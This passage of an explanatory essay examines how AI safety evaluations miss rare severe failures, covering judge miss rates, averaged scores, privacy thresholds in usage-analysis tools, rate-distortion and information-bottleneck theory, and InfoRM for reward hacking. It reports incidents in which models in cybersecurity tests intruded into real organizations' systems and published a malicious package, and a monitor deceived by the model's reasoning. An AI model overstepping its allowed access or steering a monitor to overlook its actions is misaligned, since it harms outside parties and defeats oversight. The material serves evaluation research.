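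The team then had judges of different sizes grade the same transcripts and compared their grades with GPT-5's. The critical-miss rate is the share of transcripts graded critical or high severity by GPT-5 that another judge graded low severity or a pass. It was 44% for the smallest judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, and about 10% for judges with 35 and 122 billion. When GPT-5 regraded the transcripts, its critical-miss rate against its own earlier grades was 4%, so the larger judges were not far from the best this comparison allows. But GPT-5's grades are also a model's opinion, and the rate can't count failures that GPT-5 missed too.

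Gautam and colleagues reject agreement on rankings as a test of a judge, because a judge can rank models correctly while downgrading critical cases. Suppose one model fails severely in 20 of 100 scenarios and another in 10. A judge that misses 44% of each model's failures would report about 11 and 6. The ranking would still be correct and the ratio about right, but the judge would have missed 13 of the 30 severe failures. The ranking stays correct as long as the judge misses a similar share of each model's failures, even if that share is large.

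In the running example, a judge with a 44% miss rate would catch five or six of the ten sabotage transcripts, and one with a 10% miss rate would catch nine. False alarms could distort the estimated rate more. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of the 9,990 honest transcripts, it would add 50 false cases. The measured sabotage rate would then be about 0.6%, compared with 0.5% for a model that never sabotaged anything, so an evaluator who looked only at the rate would learn very little. The judge would still be useful as a filter, because someone could read all 60 or so flagged transcripts in about a day and find the real cases among them.

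The choice of auditor also affects the results. A weak auditor may not press the target hard enough to provoke a failure. But when Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the auditor, the ordinary models scored so low that the differences between them almost vanished. The team therefore recommends matching the auditor's capability to that of the models under test. This makes sense for comparing models, but an evaluator who wants to know the worst a model might do has reason to use the strongest auditor available, even if the scores can't then be used to rank the models.

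### How a model with a critical failure can score higher

SimpleAudit converts the grades to a scale from 0 to 100 and averages them. If scenario *i* receives grade *s*ᵢ and there are *N* scenarios,

Score = (100 / 4*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ.

Suppose model A fails critically in one of 100 scenarios and gets full marks in the rest. Its grades add up to 396 out of 400, so it scores 99. Model B never fails critically but has eight slight lapses, each graded 3. Its grades add up to 392, so it scores 98. On this scale, one critical failure lowers the score as much as four slight lapses, so model A scores higher even if its failure was sabotaging a hospital's records and model B's lapses were only minor carelessness.

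The remedy is to report the critical rate, the share of scenarios that end in the most severe grade, alongside the mean. The critical rate is 1% for model A and 0% for model B. Gautam and colleagues report it separately because a high mean can hide severe failures.

They tried both measures on two families of models that a Norwegian public agency could run on its own computers, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3. They tested four sizes of each, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 36 Norwegian scenarios, with ten runs per scenario. The results for the largest size were:

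| Scenarios | Mean score, Borealis minus Gemma 3 (points) | Critical rate, Borealis minus Gemma 3 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.0 | −7.5 |
| Healthcare | +8.2 | −9.0 |
| Language | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| Public sector | +8.2 | −12.0 |
| Safety | +5.0 | −11.2 |

Borealis does better overall on both measures. But on the language scenarios it has the higher mean and also more critical failures, so which model is safer there depends on whether the agency cares more about typical quality or the worst outcomes. Gautam and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report the scores, differences, critical rates and uncertainty together rather than reduce them to a ranking.

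The reversal is weak evidence about these two models. The published percentages imply eight language scenarios with ten runs each, so 3.8 points is a difference of three conversations out of 80, which could easily be chance. It is also the only one of the 16 comparisons (four sizes in four categories) in which the mean and the critical rate favor different models, so in this case study the mean score was usually a good guide to which model failed critically more often.

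That is probably because critical failures were so common. They made up 15.3% of results for the largest Borealis model and 22.8% for the largest Gemma 3, enough to lower the mean substantially. Sabotage in 1 of 1,000 scenarios could lower a score by at most 0.1 points, while the largest Borealis model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5. The mean would therefore stop tracking severe failures once they became rare.

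A critical rate solves the averaging problem, but it still depends on the sample containing a failure and the judge recognizing it. Zero critical failures in 100 independent scenarios is consistent with a true rate of almost 3%. Repeating a few scenarios many times measures those scenarios more precisely but shows little about situations outside the sample.

### Groups too small to report

Some tools deliberately remove small groups to protect the people in them. Anthropic developed one such tool, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), to study how people use Claude. A model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Researchers see these descriptions but not the conversations. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, because a description of a small group could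 reveal who is in it.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how an attacker might extract private information from Clio, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group that is too small. With a minimum of 50, the ten sabotage transcripts in the running example would disappear even if the software had grouped them perfectly. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a behavior would have to occur in at least 1 in 5,000 to reach that minimum.

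Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has used samples of about that size for studies by outside researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company merges some undersized groups, so one description can cover several unrelated activities. The company also plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially. Privacy testers had linked one group to a popular open-source project, although they couldn't identify any users. Raising the minimum is reasonable for privacy, but it will make the tool less sensitive to rare behavior.

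Anthropic warns, however, that the descriptions of the remaining groups sometimes overstate safety problems. The tool's instructions slightly favor descriptions that clearly name harmful behavior. Anthropic also advises researchers not to estimate how often a harm occurs from the size of a group, and recommends using classifiers with fixed categories instead.

For its own safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and limits access to a small number of authorized staff. Tamkin and colleagues report that these investigations uncovered a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so the abuse was visible only because many accounts were making similar requests. Removing the minimum helps find small coordinated groups, but the team considers Clio unsuitable for finding a single example of extreme misuse because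 it detects patterns across many conversations.

### How the 2026 cybersecurity-test incidents came to light

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how much work it can take to find a few severe cases among many transcripts. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden data. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open, and in a few runs Claude broke into the systems of real organizations.

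Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, across six of the runs. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had known about the error, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have missed all six about 96% of the time.

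Even this review was incomplete. The AI agents that Anthropic used for the search had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, according to its September 2026 assessment. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Anthropic could search this broadly because it knew what trace to look for, which evaluators usually don't know for a new kind of failure.

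Anthropic says its auditing before release "did not warn us" that misalignment this severe was present. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic had trained two versions of this model and released the one that did slightly worse on its alignment evaluations. The difference was within the usual variation between runs, and the released version scored about as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

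Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. When it built such a test afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because the auditor tried to provoke harmful actions and the models correctly believed they were in a simulation. But averaging this scenario with many others could easily hide the large gap between the models.

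The incidents also show that a judge's misses may not be random. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. People had trouble interpreting the transcripts too. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. If a model can explain away its most serious failures, a judge could miss those failures and still have a low miss rate overall.

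A separate, much smaller test found similar behavior. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. At that rate, 13 runs would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Because the behavior was common under those conditions, choosing the right scenario mattered far more than collecting a large sample.

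## What rate-distortion theory says is dropped

Even if the sample contains all ten sabotage transcripts and the judge labels every one correctly, compressing the labels into a few scores can lose the evidence of sabotage. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed in papers from 1948 and 1959, gives the smallest possible error for a description of a given length. An evaluator can use it to work out whether every summary this short would have lost that evidence, or whether the loss came from how the summary measured error.

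### The fewest bits for a given error

The rate is the average number of bits that a description keeps about each transcript. The distortion is the average error in that description, as scored by a distortion measure. Cover and Thomas's information theory textbook defines this measure as the penalty for representing one symbol by another. For numerical labels, the usual choice is the squared difference between the true and reconstructed values. For yes/no labels, it is often Hamming distortion, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

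The rate-distortion function R(*D*) is the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below *D*:

R(*D*) = min I(*X*; *Z*), over all descriptions *Z* of *X* whose average distortion is at most *D*.

Here *X* is the original set of labels and I(*X*; *Z*) is the mutual information between the labels and their description. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) also gives the inverse, the distortion-rate function, which is the smallest distortion possible with a given number of bits. This function suits an evaluator who has already decided how much to report.

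No method can do better than R(*D*), and methods usually come close to it only by describing many transcripts together. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) applies this limit to language models that memorize unrelated facts. If each fact has ten equally likely answers, perfect recall takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits of memory can hold about 48 facts. A model trained on more facts than that must get some of them wrong. When the team trained Qwen3-8B on invented facts with its trainable memory held fixed, its errors on those facts rose as their number grew.

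All the facts in that experiment matter equally, so the theory gives no reason to keep one over another. But the labels on a transcript differ in how much error they can cause, and an optimal description uses more bits for those that can cause more.

### How reverse water-filling divides the bits

The easiest case to solve is a label with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, variance σ² and squared-error distortion. With no bits at all, the best reconstruction is the mean, and its average squared error is σ². To get the error down to a smaller value *D* takes

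R(*D*) = ½ log₂(σ²/*D*) bits.

This follows because a Gaussian has the most uncertainty of any distribution with a given variance. An error with a mean square of *D* therefore leaves at most as much uncertainty as a Gaussian of variance *D*, and the description has to remove the rest. Each additional bit cuts the mean squared error to a quarter.

Now take several independent Gaussian labels with variances σᵢ² and a limit on their total error. The evaluator has to choose an error *D*ᵢ for each label that minimizes the total number of bits. Reducing *D*ᵢ by a tiny amount costs bits in proportion to 1/*D*ᵢ, so accuracy is expensive where the error is already small. If two labels have different errors, the evaluator can save bits by letting the smaller error grow slightly and shrinking the larger one by the same amount. This stops working only when the errors are equal, so every label that gets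 any bits ends up with the same error, λ. A label whose variance is below λ gets none, because reporting its mean already gives an error smaller than λ. Altogether,

bits for label *i* = ½ log₂(σᵢ²/λ) if σᵢ² > λ, and otherwise 0.

This rule is called reverse water-filling, and λ is the water level. As λ falls, the code uses more bits and begins to include more labels, in order of variance from highest to lowest.

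In the running example, we assume warmth, caution and deference are independent, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The sabotage flag has a variance of about 0.001, and for now we treat it as Gaussian too.

| Label | Variance | Bits at water level 0.05 | Bits at water level 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Caution | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Sabotage | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

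At a water level of 0.05, the description uses about 5 bits per transcript and has a total squared error of 0.151. Ignoring sabotage accounts for 0.001 of that, less than 1%. No bits go to sabotage until the water level drops below 0.001 and the total passes about 13.4 bits. By then, the description records warmth to within about a thirtieth of a standard deviation, probably far finer than any judge model can grade it.

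### Keeping the flag costs 0.0114 bits

The sabotage flag is not Gaussian, since it is 0 in 9,990 transcripts and 1 in the other ten. The Stanford Data Compression Class's *Lossy compression theory* explains that the Gaussian is a good worst-case assumption when we know only the data's means, variances and correlations. Describing the real flag might therefore take far fewer bits than the calculation above suggests.

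For a yes/no label with base rate *p* below one half and Hamming distortion, the exact result is

R(*D*) = h(*p*) − h(*D*) for *D* below *p*, and 0 from *D* = *p* upward,

where h is the entropy of a yes/no label. A description that always answers "no sabotage" uses no bits and is wrong in 0.1% of transcripts. If the evaluator allows an error rate of 0.001, this is optimal. It is also 99.9% accurate and completely useless for finding sabotage.

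A description with no errors takes h(0.001), or 0.0114 bits per transcript. For 10,000 transcripts that is 114 bits, enough to list the ten cases. The three value scores take about 50,000 bits at a water level of 0.05, so adding the list would lengthen the description by about 0.2%.

An incomplete list can still be useful. In *Rate Distortion Behavior of Sparse Sources*, Weidmann and Vetterli (2012) prove that R(*D*) becomes almost a straight line when ones are rare. Halving the error rate of the sabotage flag takes about 46% of the bits needed to record it without error. They conclude that no complex lossy method is necessary, since one can record the positions of the ones in order until the bits run out.

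So a summary loses the flag because its distortion measure gives the flag little weight, not because it lacks room. When the evaluator adds up squared errors over the four labels, missing a case of sabotage adds 1 to the total, the same as getting the warmth of a single transcript wrong by one standard deviation. Minimizing total squared error on the raw labels therefore treats these two mistakes as equally bad, which few evaluators would defend.

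Even so, an ideal method would start keeping the flag at a much lower bit total than the Gaussian calculation implies. At a water level of 0.05, additional bits used on warmth reduce the squared error by about 0.07 per bit. Fully describing the real flag removes an error of 0.001 for 0.0114 bits, or about 0.09 per bit. An ideal method that treats the flag as a yes/no label therefore starts allocating bits to it when the total reaches about 4.2 bits, compared with 13.4 for the Gaussian stand-in. For a behavior that occurs once in a million transcripts, the figures are about 5.7 and 28.4 bits.

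A summary that can list exceptions can therefore preserve rare behavior much more easily than variance alone would suggest. A value space usually can't list them, because it describes every transcript with the same few coordinates.

### What changes when a miss costs 1,000

Hamming distortion gives a missed case of sabotage the same weight as a false alarm. Suppose the evaluator instead assigns a distortion of 1,000 to a miss and 1 to a false alarm. Always answering "no sabotage" now gives a total distortion of 10,000 over the 10,000 transcripts, up from 10. Flagging every transcript gives 9,990, so a description with no bits does about equally badly either way.

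The evaluator can do far better with a few bits. If the allowed distortion is 500 units, the shortest description is a list of about 510 transcripts that includes practically all of the sabotage. It takes 0.0043 bits per transcript, less than half as many as an exact list, because it can include false alarms. A person can then read the 510 transcripts and find the ten that contain sabotage. If misses and false alarms counted equally, a list with 500 false alarms would score 50 times worse than no list.

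A similar change of weights works for numerical labels. *Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studies how to shrink neural networks, which consist of millions of numerical parameters. It measures distortion by how much the network's outputs change, so an error in an influential parameter counts more. For a linear model, the optimal rule is a weighted form of reverse water-filling: a parameter gets bits when its variance times its importance exceeds the water level. In tests on image-recognition networks, the weighted objective gave a better trade-off between size and accuracy than the baseline.

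In the running example, a weight of 1,000 raises the sabotage flag's effective variance from 0.001 to about 1. At a water level of 0.05, a Gaussian stand-in for the flag would then get about 2.2 bits, as many as warmth. The real flag never needs more than 0.0114 bits, so the 2.2 means only that sabotage now has the same priority as warmth. At that water level, any weight above 50 would give sabotage some bits. Rarer behaviors need larger weights, and a 1-in-a-million behavior would need one above 50,000.

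### Who sets the price

Gao and colleagues could calculate their weights because a parameter's effect on a network's output is measurable. No comparable measurement exists for the harm of a sabotaged task relative to a misjudged tone. Rate-distortion theory takes the distortion measure as given, so someone has to choose those weights.

Many evaluators give rare labels more weight without noticing. Analysts often standardize labels before fitting dimensions, which divides each squared error by the label's variance. For the sabotage flag, this sets a weight of about 1,001, close to the weight in the example. But these weights depend only on how often a behavior occurs, not on how severe it is. If the model also writes a limerick in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts, missing a limerick counts as much as missing an act of sabotage.

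A developer can decide how much weight to give a miss by asking how many false alarms a person should be willing to read to avoid one miss. At the pace assumed earlier, about 60 transcripts a day, a weight of 1,000 means 17 days of reading. That seems low for a model that might tamper with a hospital's records, and high for one that sometimes skips a test in a hobby project. The same behavior can therefore deserve different weights in different uses, but a developer who publishes one set of scores for all customers has to pick a single weight.

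Developers may also have an incentive to give missed failures too little weight. They pay for the extra reading and any release delay, while much of the harm from a missed failure falls on users and the public. A regulator or outside evaluator might choose a higher weight, but they would have their own biases and would usually know less about how the model works.

For known behaviors, it is probably better to avoid needing an agreed weight. The flag takes so few bits that an evaluator can report it separately, next to the value scores, and let each reader decide how much it matters. This is also a reason to report the separate critical rate that Gautam and colleagues recommend.

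### When nobody has named the behavior

Both a penalty and a separate flag require someone to name the behavior in advance. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) proposes a distortion measure that doesn't. The user states which changes to the data should never matter, and the method tries to keep whatever is needed to predict anything those changes don't affect. For example, if the order of a series of coin flips is irrelevant, it only needs to store the number of heads. The paper's image compressor treats different versions of the same image as equivalent. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it used over 1,000 times fewer bits than JPEG without making the images harder to classify.

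An evaluator could try this with transcripts by declaring that paraphrases and name changes don't matter. The description would then have to preserve everything else, including whether the model disabled a test, even if nobody had thought to check for sabotage. It would probably take many more bits than a few value scores.

The guarantee is also weak for rare behavior. Dubois and colleagues measure distortion on the prediction task that compression hurts most, but they average the loss on that task over all the data. A description that ignores sabotage raises the log-loss for predicting it by only 0.0114 bits, so an evaluator who tolerates a loss of 0.02 bits could lose the sabotage flag completely. To protect rare behavior, the tolerance has to be well below the entropy of the rarest behavior that matters, so the evaluator still has to decide which behaviors matter.

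Another option is to require the reconstructed data to have an overall distribution close to that of the original data. Researchers call this a perception constraint because it keeps compressed images looking natural. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) shows that when this constraint and the distortion limit are both active, every component of a Gaussian source gets a positive rate, including those that ordinary reverse water-filling would drop. So what a description leaves out depends on the criterion as well as the data. But a positive rate can be extremely small, and reconstructed data can have the right overall distribution while showing sabotage in the wrong transcripts. Such data would be good enough to estimate how often sabotage occurs, but not to identify the transcripts that contain it.

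### Principal components follow the Gaussian rule

Reverse water-filling assumes independent labels, but real labels are correlated. The Stanford course handles this by rotating the data into uncorrelated directions, which leaves squared errors unchanged. The evaluator then applies the water level to the variances along these directions. The directions are the principal components, so principal component analysis ranks information in the same order as reverse water-filling. However, principal component analysis keeps the top few directions at full precision and discards the rest, whereas water-filling gives each direction a different number of bits.

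This choice approximates a table of data with the smallest total squared error possible for *r* directions, by a theorem of Eckart, Young and Mirsky cited in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011). An evaluator who objects to losing the sabotage flag therefore has to choose a goal other than small total squared error, because no better algorithm for that goal exists within this class of summaries.

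The analysis can also lose a combination of labels even when each label has a large variance. In the earlier example, warmth and deference rise together along the first direction, and keeping only that direction drops a variance of 0.4 along the direction in which they differ. The resulting summary can't distinguish a warm model that resists bad instructions from a cold one that follows them, a difference that may matter a lot for safety.

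Weidmann and Vetterli also point out that principal component analysis uses the statistics of the data to choose which directions to keep, and keeps the same ones for every sample. Modern image compression instead chooses which details to store for each image, so it can use more bits on a sharp edge wherever one occurs. A list of sabotaged transcripts is adaptive in the same way, because it uses bits only for the transcripts that were sabotaged. With fixed directions, the flag comes last of the four labels no matter how precisely the evaluator reports the other three. The Gaussian calculation is therefore a better guide to what value spaces drop than the more favorable figures for an ideal method.

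A higher weight helps here too, but in a table of several hundred standardized labels it may have to be very high. If the last component the evaluator keeps has a variance of 10, an uncorrelated sabotage flag needs a weight of more than 10,000 to displace it.

### A detection limit in small samples

So far we have assumed that the variances are known exactly. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the components from noisy scores, and this fails for some weak patterns even though the data contain plenty of evidence for them.

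Consider a table with *n* rows for models and *p* columns for scenarios. Each entry is a model's score on a scenario, measured from the average and divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that the table contains a single real pattern, in which some models depart from the average on some scenarios. The strength of the pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that in large tables with Gaussian noise, the leading component captures part of the pattern only if

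strength > (*np*)^(1/4).

Below this threshold, the overlap between the leading component and the real pattern shrinks to zero as the table grows.

In the largest EigenBench experiment, Chang and colleagues had 37 models judge one another over 2,000 scenarios. For a table of that size, the threshold is about 16.5. Suppose one model departs from the others by one noise unit on 100 of the scenarios. The strength of this pattern is √100, or 10, so principal component analysis would miss it. But if the evaluator adds up that model's scores on those 100 scenarios, the total shifts by 100 units with a random error of only 10. A deviation of ten standard errors practically never happens by chance.

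The two methods differ so much because principal component analysis searches every weighting of the models and scenarios, and some weighting always fits the noise well. In a table of this size, the strongest pattern in pure noise has a strength of about 51. The targeted test examines only one weighting, so noise is much less likely to produce a large value.

Several things could raise the pattern above the threshold:

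- The model could depart by one unit on more than 272 scenarios.
- Three models could share the same 100 problem scenarios, which gives a strength of 17.3. Failures common to several models are easier to find this way than failures of a single one.
- The departure could be larger. Two units on 100 scenarios give a strength of 20.

Even at a strength of 20, recovery is only partial. The formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give a squared overlap of about 0.49 with the true pattern across models and 0.09 with the pattern across scenarios, where 1 would be perfect. The evaluator might notice that one model is unusual but would have little idea which scenarios it misbehaves in.

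Testing more scenarios helps, but slowly. If the model departs by one noise unit on 5% of scenarios, the pattern crosses the threshold at 14,800 scenarios. At 0.1%, the base rate in the running example, crossing it takes 37 million. A distortion measure that gives severe failures more extreme scores also makes them easier to detect. At the same 0.1% rate, departures of five noise units cross the threshold at about 59,000 scenarios.

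These figures are approximate. The theorem describes tables that grow in both directions, so with only 37 rows the real transition would be gradual. It also assumes the noise is independent and equally strong everywhere. Real tables also contain other patterns, such as general differences in warmth, which would usually take up the leading components first.

The comparison also favors the targeted test because an evaluator usually doesn't know which 100 scenarios to examine. Averaging the model's scores over all 2,000 scenarios wouldn't be enough, because the deviation would be only 2.2 standard errors, and at least one of the 36 ordinary models would exceed that by chance more than a third of the time. But if the evaluator divides the scenarios into 20 categories of 100 and all the problem scenarios fall into one of them, testing each model separately in each category would easily find the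 problem. The largest chance deviation among these 740 tests would usually be a little over three standard errors, far below the ten that the problem scenarios produce. If the problem scenarios were instead spread evenly over the categories, each category would contain five, and the model would deviate by only half a standard error in each.

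## What the information bottleneck keeps and loses

In rate-distortion theory, the evaluator decides how much each error matters. In the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 2000, the evaluator instead chooses a relevance variable, *Y*, which is whatever the summary should help predict. How much each error matters is then derived from *Y*. The evaluator doesn't have to weigh an error in warmth against an error in caution, but what the summary keeps depends on the choice of *Y*.

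As before, *T* is the transcript and *V* its value scores. (Papers on the subject usually write *X* for the original data and *T* or *Z* for the compressed version.) The information bottleneck looks for the scores that minimize

I(*T*; *V*) − β I(*V*; *Y*).

The first term is the rate. The second is the number of bits the scores provide about *Y*, multiplied by a factor β that the evaluator chooses. At β = 5, another bit about *Y* is worth having if it adds less than five bits to the rate.

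Tishby, Pereira and Bialek showed that the best scores place transcript *t* at position *v* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*v*) · 2^(−β · KL[*p*(*y*|*t*) ‖ *p*(*y*|*v*)]).

The distortion measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra log-loss from forecasting *Y* with the scores alone instead of the full transcript. If two transcripts support the same forecast of *Y*, the formula treats them identically, even if one contains sabotage.

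### What processing cannot add

The evaluator computes the scores from the transcript and nothing else. According to the data-processing inequality, such a step can't create information, which sets two limits:

- I(*V*; *Y*) ≤ I(*T*; *Y*). The scores can't provide more information about *Y* than the transcript does. Likewise, an average or ranking computed from the scores can't provide more than the scores do.
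- I(*V*; *Y*) ≤ I(*T*; *V*). The scores can't provide more information about *Y* than they keep about the transcript altogether.

*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) uses the second limit to show that β must exceed 1. Otherwise, the penalty for keeping each bit about *Y* is at least as large as the reward, so an empty summary, which gives all transcripts the same score, is optimal.

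The inequality also limits what the scores can reveal about a dangerous behavior, *D*. The best scores depend on the transcript only through the forecast of *Y* it supports, so they can't contain more information about *D* than that forecast does. If transcripts with and without sabotage support the same forecasts, ideal compression removes all information about the sabotage, however high β is. Real value spaces don't compress ideally, so they may happen to keep some of it.

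### Value labels and safety labels

Suppose *Y* is the earlier split into a more cautious and a less cautious half, with all the sabotage in the less cautious half. The ideal score records only which half a transcript belongs to, which provides about 9% of the information needed to tell whether it involves sabotage. Changing β cannot raise that percentage.

Published value spaces don't use this objective, but some have something close to its relevance variable, *Y*. Chang and colleagues choose the number of dimensions in EigenBench by how well the fit predicts held-out comparisons, so *Y* is in effect the judges' preferences under a constitution. Information about sabotage would improve those predictions only if it changed which response the judges preferred.

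If *Y* is instead the sabotage label, the ideal score is the flag itself, which keeps all 0.0114 bits. Dubois and colleagues note that with a single known task, the shortest description essentially stores the predicted label. If a transcript doesn't settle whether sabotage occurred, the description stores the probability that it did. Such a score would be useful for detecting sabotage, but it would contain no information about warmth unless warm models sabotaged more or less often than cold ones.

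An evaluator who wants both could let *Y* be the pair of labels.

### A ceiling of 0.0114 bits

The caution label and the sabotage flag together have an entropy of about 1.0104 bits. A score that records only caution captures 1 bit, or 99%, so someone checking how much relevant information the summary keeps would probably be satisfied with it.

Ideal compression would still keep the flag. With error-free labels, storing both provides one bit about *Y* per bit of rate, which is worthwhile at any β above 1. The flag is at risk when space is limited or the fit is imperfect, because leaving it out increases the log-loss so little. For example, if the log-loss on single transcripts has a standard deviation of 1 bit, the average over 10,000 transcripts has a standard error of 0.01 bits. If the evaluator tests two summaries on separate samples of this size, the flag's benefit could easily be too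 small to detect.

The ceiling also doesn't depend on how harmful the sabotage is, because mutual information isn't weighted by severity unless the evaluator adds weights. One way to do this is to train on a sample in which half the transcripts contain sabotage, which raises the ceiling to 1 bit. But the summary is then tuned to data in which sabotage is common, so the evaluator has to recheck how often the summary leads to false alarms at the real base rate.

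### How noisy labels delay learning

Errors in the labels cause a separate problem. Wu and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of the labels on images of handwritten zeros and ones, then trained networks with a bottleneck at many values of β. The networks did no better than guessing below a β of 3.25, and their accuracy rose sharply above it. With much noisier labels, learning sometimes began only at a β of around 500.

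The learnability threshold is the value of β above which some summary beats the empty one. Wu and colleagues prove that any β greater than 1/ρ² is above this threshold. The maximal correlation, ρ, is the largest correlation between any numerical function of the data and any numerical function of the label. In the running example, ρ is the ordinary correlation between true sabotage and the judge's label if the judge's errors are random.

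Suppose the judge catches 90% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of honest transcripts. It then flags about 109 of the 10,000 transcripts, but only nine of those flagged contain sabotage. Wu and colleagues' formula for noisy labels gives a bound of 13.6. The bound would be 1.25 if half of all transcripts contained sabotage.

| Sabotage caught | Honest transcripts flagged | 1/ρ² at a base rate of 0.001 | 1/ρ² at a base rate of 0.5 |
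|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 13.6 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1% | 11.1 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 0% | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

False alarms account for nearly all of the increase. If a person reads the 109 flagged transcripts, which takes about two days, and removes the false alarms, the bound drops from 13.6 to 1.11. Catching the remaining 10% of sabotage instead would lower it only to 11.1. Without errors, the threshold is 1 at every base rate, as Wu and colleagues prove for labels that the data fully determine, so rarity alone doesn't stop a bottleneck from learning.

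The figure of 13.6 also overstates the problem, because learning is guaranteed above that value but can also occur below it. The exact threshold is the smallest possible ratio of I(*T*; *V*) to I(*V*; *Y*). For this judge, it is about 1.84 at a base rate of 0.001 and 1.22 at 0.5. At the lower base rate, for example, recording the true sabotage flag takes 0.0114 bits and provides 0.0055 bits about the judge's noisy label, so it is worthwhile once β exceeds about 2.1.

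Wu and colleagues derived their bound by asking when small changes to an empty summary start to help, but recording the whole flag is not a small change. Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2021), in *Perturbation Theory for the Information Bottleneck*, also disagree with earlier attempts to calculate when learning begins, and attribute the discrepancy to a flawed assumption. The higher figure might still matter in practice, because between 1.84 and 13.6 a better summary than the empty one exists, but a training method that improves in small steps may not find it.

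Common values also tend to enter the summary before rare behavior. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) describes how the best summary gains new components one at a time as β rises, starting with those that have the highest maximal correlation with *Y*. Suppose *Y* also includes an evenly split warmth label that is wrong 10% of the time. Its threshold is about 1.56, so warmth enters before sabotage by either calculation. The two thresholds are fairly close by the exact figures, though, and an evaluator who can use a β of 3 should in principle capture both.

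All of this assumes that the judge's errors are random. If a judge makes the same mistake whenever it reads a certain kind of transcript, the mistake is predictable from the transcript, and the bottleneck keeps it as if it were real information about *Y*. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation may have made this kind of mistake. A larger β wouldn't help, because the summary would only reproduce the judge's mistake more accurately.

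### InfoRM and reward hacking

Researchers have applied the information bottleneck to reward hacking, a safety problem, with human preference as the relevance variable. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. Reward hacking occurs when the language model finds responses that score well but that people wouldn't like. For example, the reward model may have learned that longer responses are usually better, and the language model then pads its answers.

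Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove such misleading features by compressing each response before scoring it. Their reward model works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and response and produces the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution for each coordinate of a latent vector.
2. The system draws a vector from this distribution, and a small network converts it into a reward.
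3. Training rewards correct predictions of which response people preferred and penalizes distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. This penalty is an upper bound on how much information the vector keeps about the response.

The team first tested InfoRM in a simulation, with a larger reward model in place of the human raters, so the "true" score was known. They deliberately mislabeled 25% of the training pairs. With an ordinary reward model, the true score eventually fell while the learned reward kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising. In a test with real human preferences, GPT-4 compared a language model trained with InfoRM to one trained with an ordinary reward model, on prompts that asked for help. The InfoRM-trained model won 54.5% of comparisons and lost 12%.

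The compressed space also helped detect hacked responses. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 identify these by signs such as excessive caution, ignoring the user's intent and meaningless repetition. Most of them lay far from the responses the language model gave before this training. The team's first warning measure grouped the new responses into clusters, multiplied each cluster's size by its distance from the nearest old response, and added up the results. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the total jumped between training steps 600 and 700. But because the measure weights clusters by size, a handful of strange responses has little effect on it.

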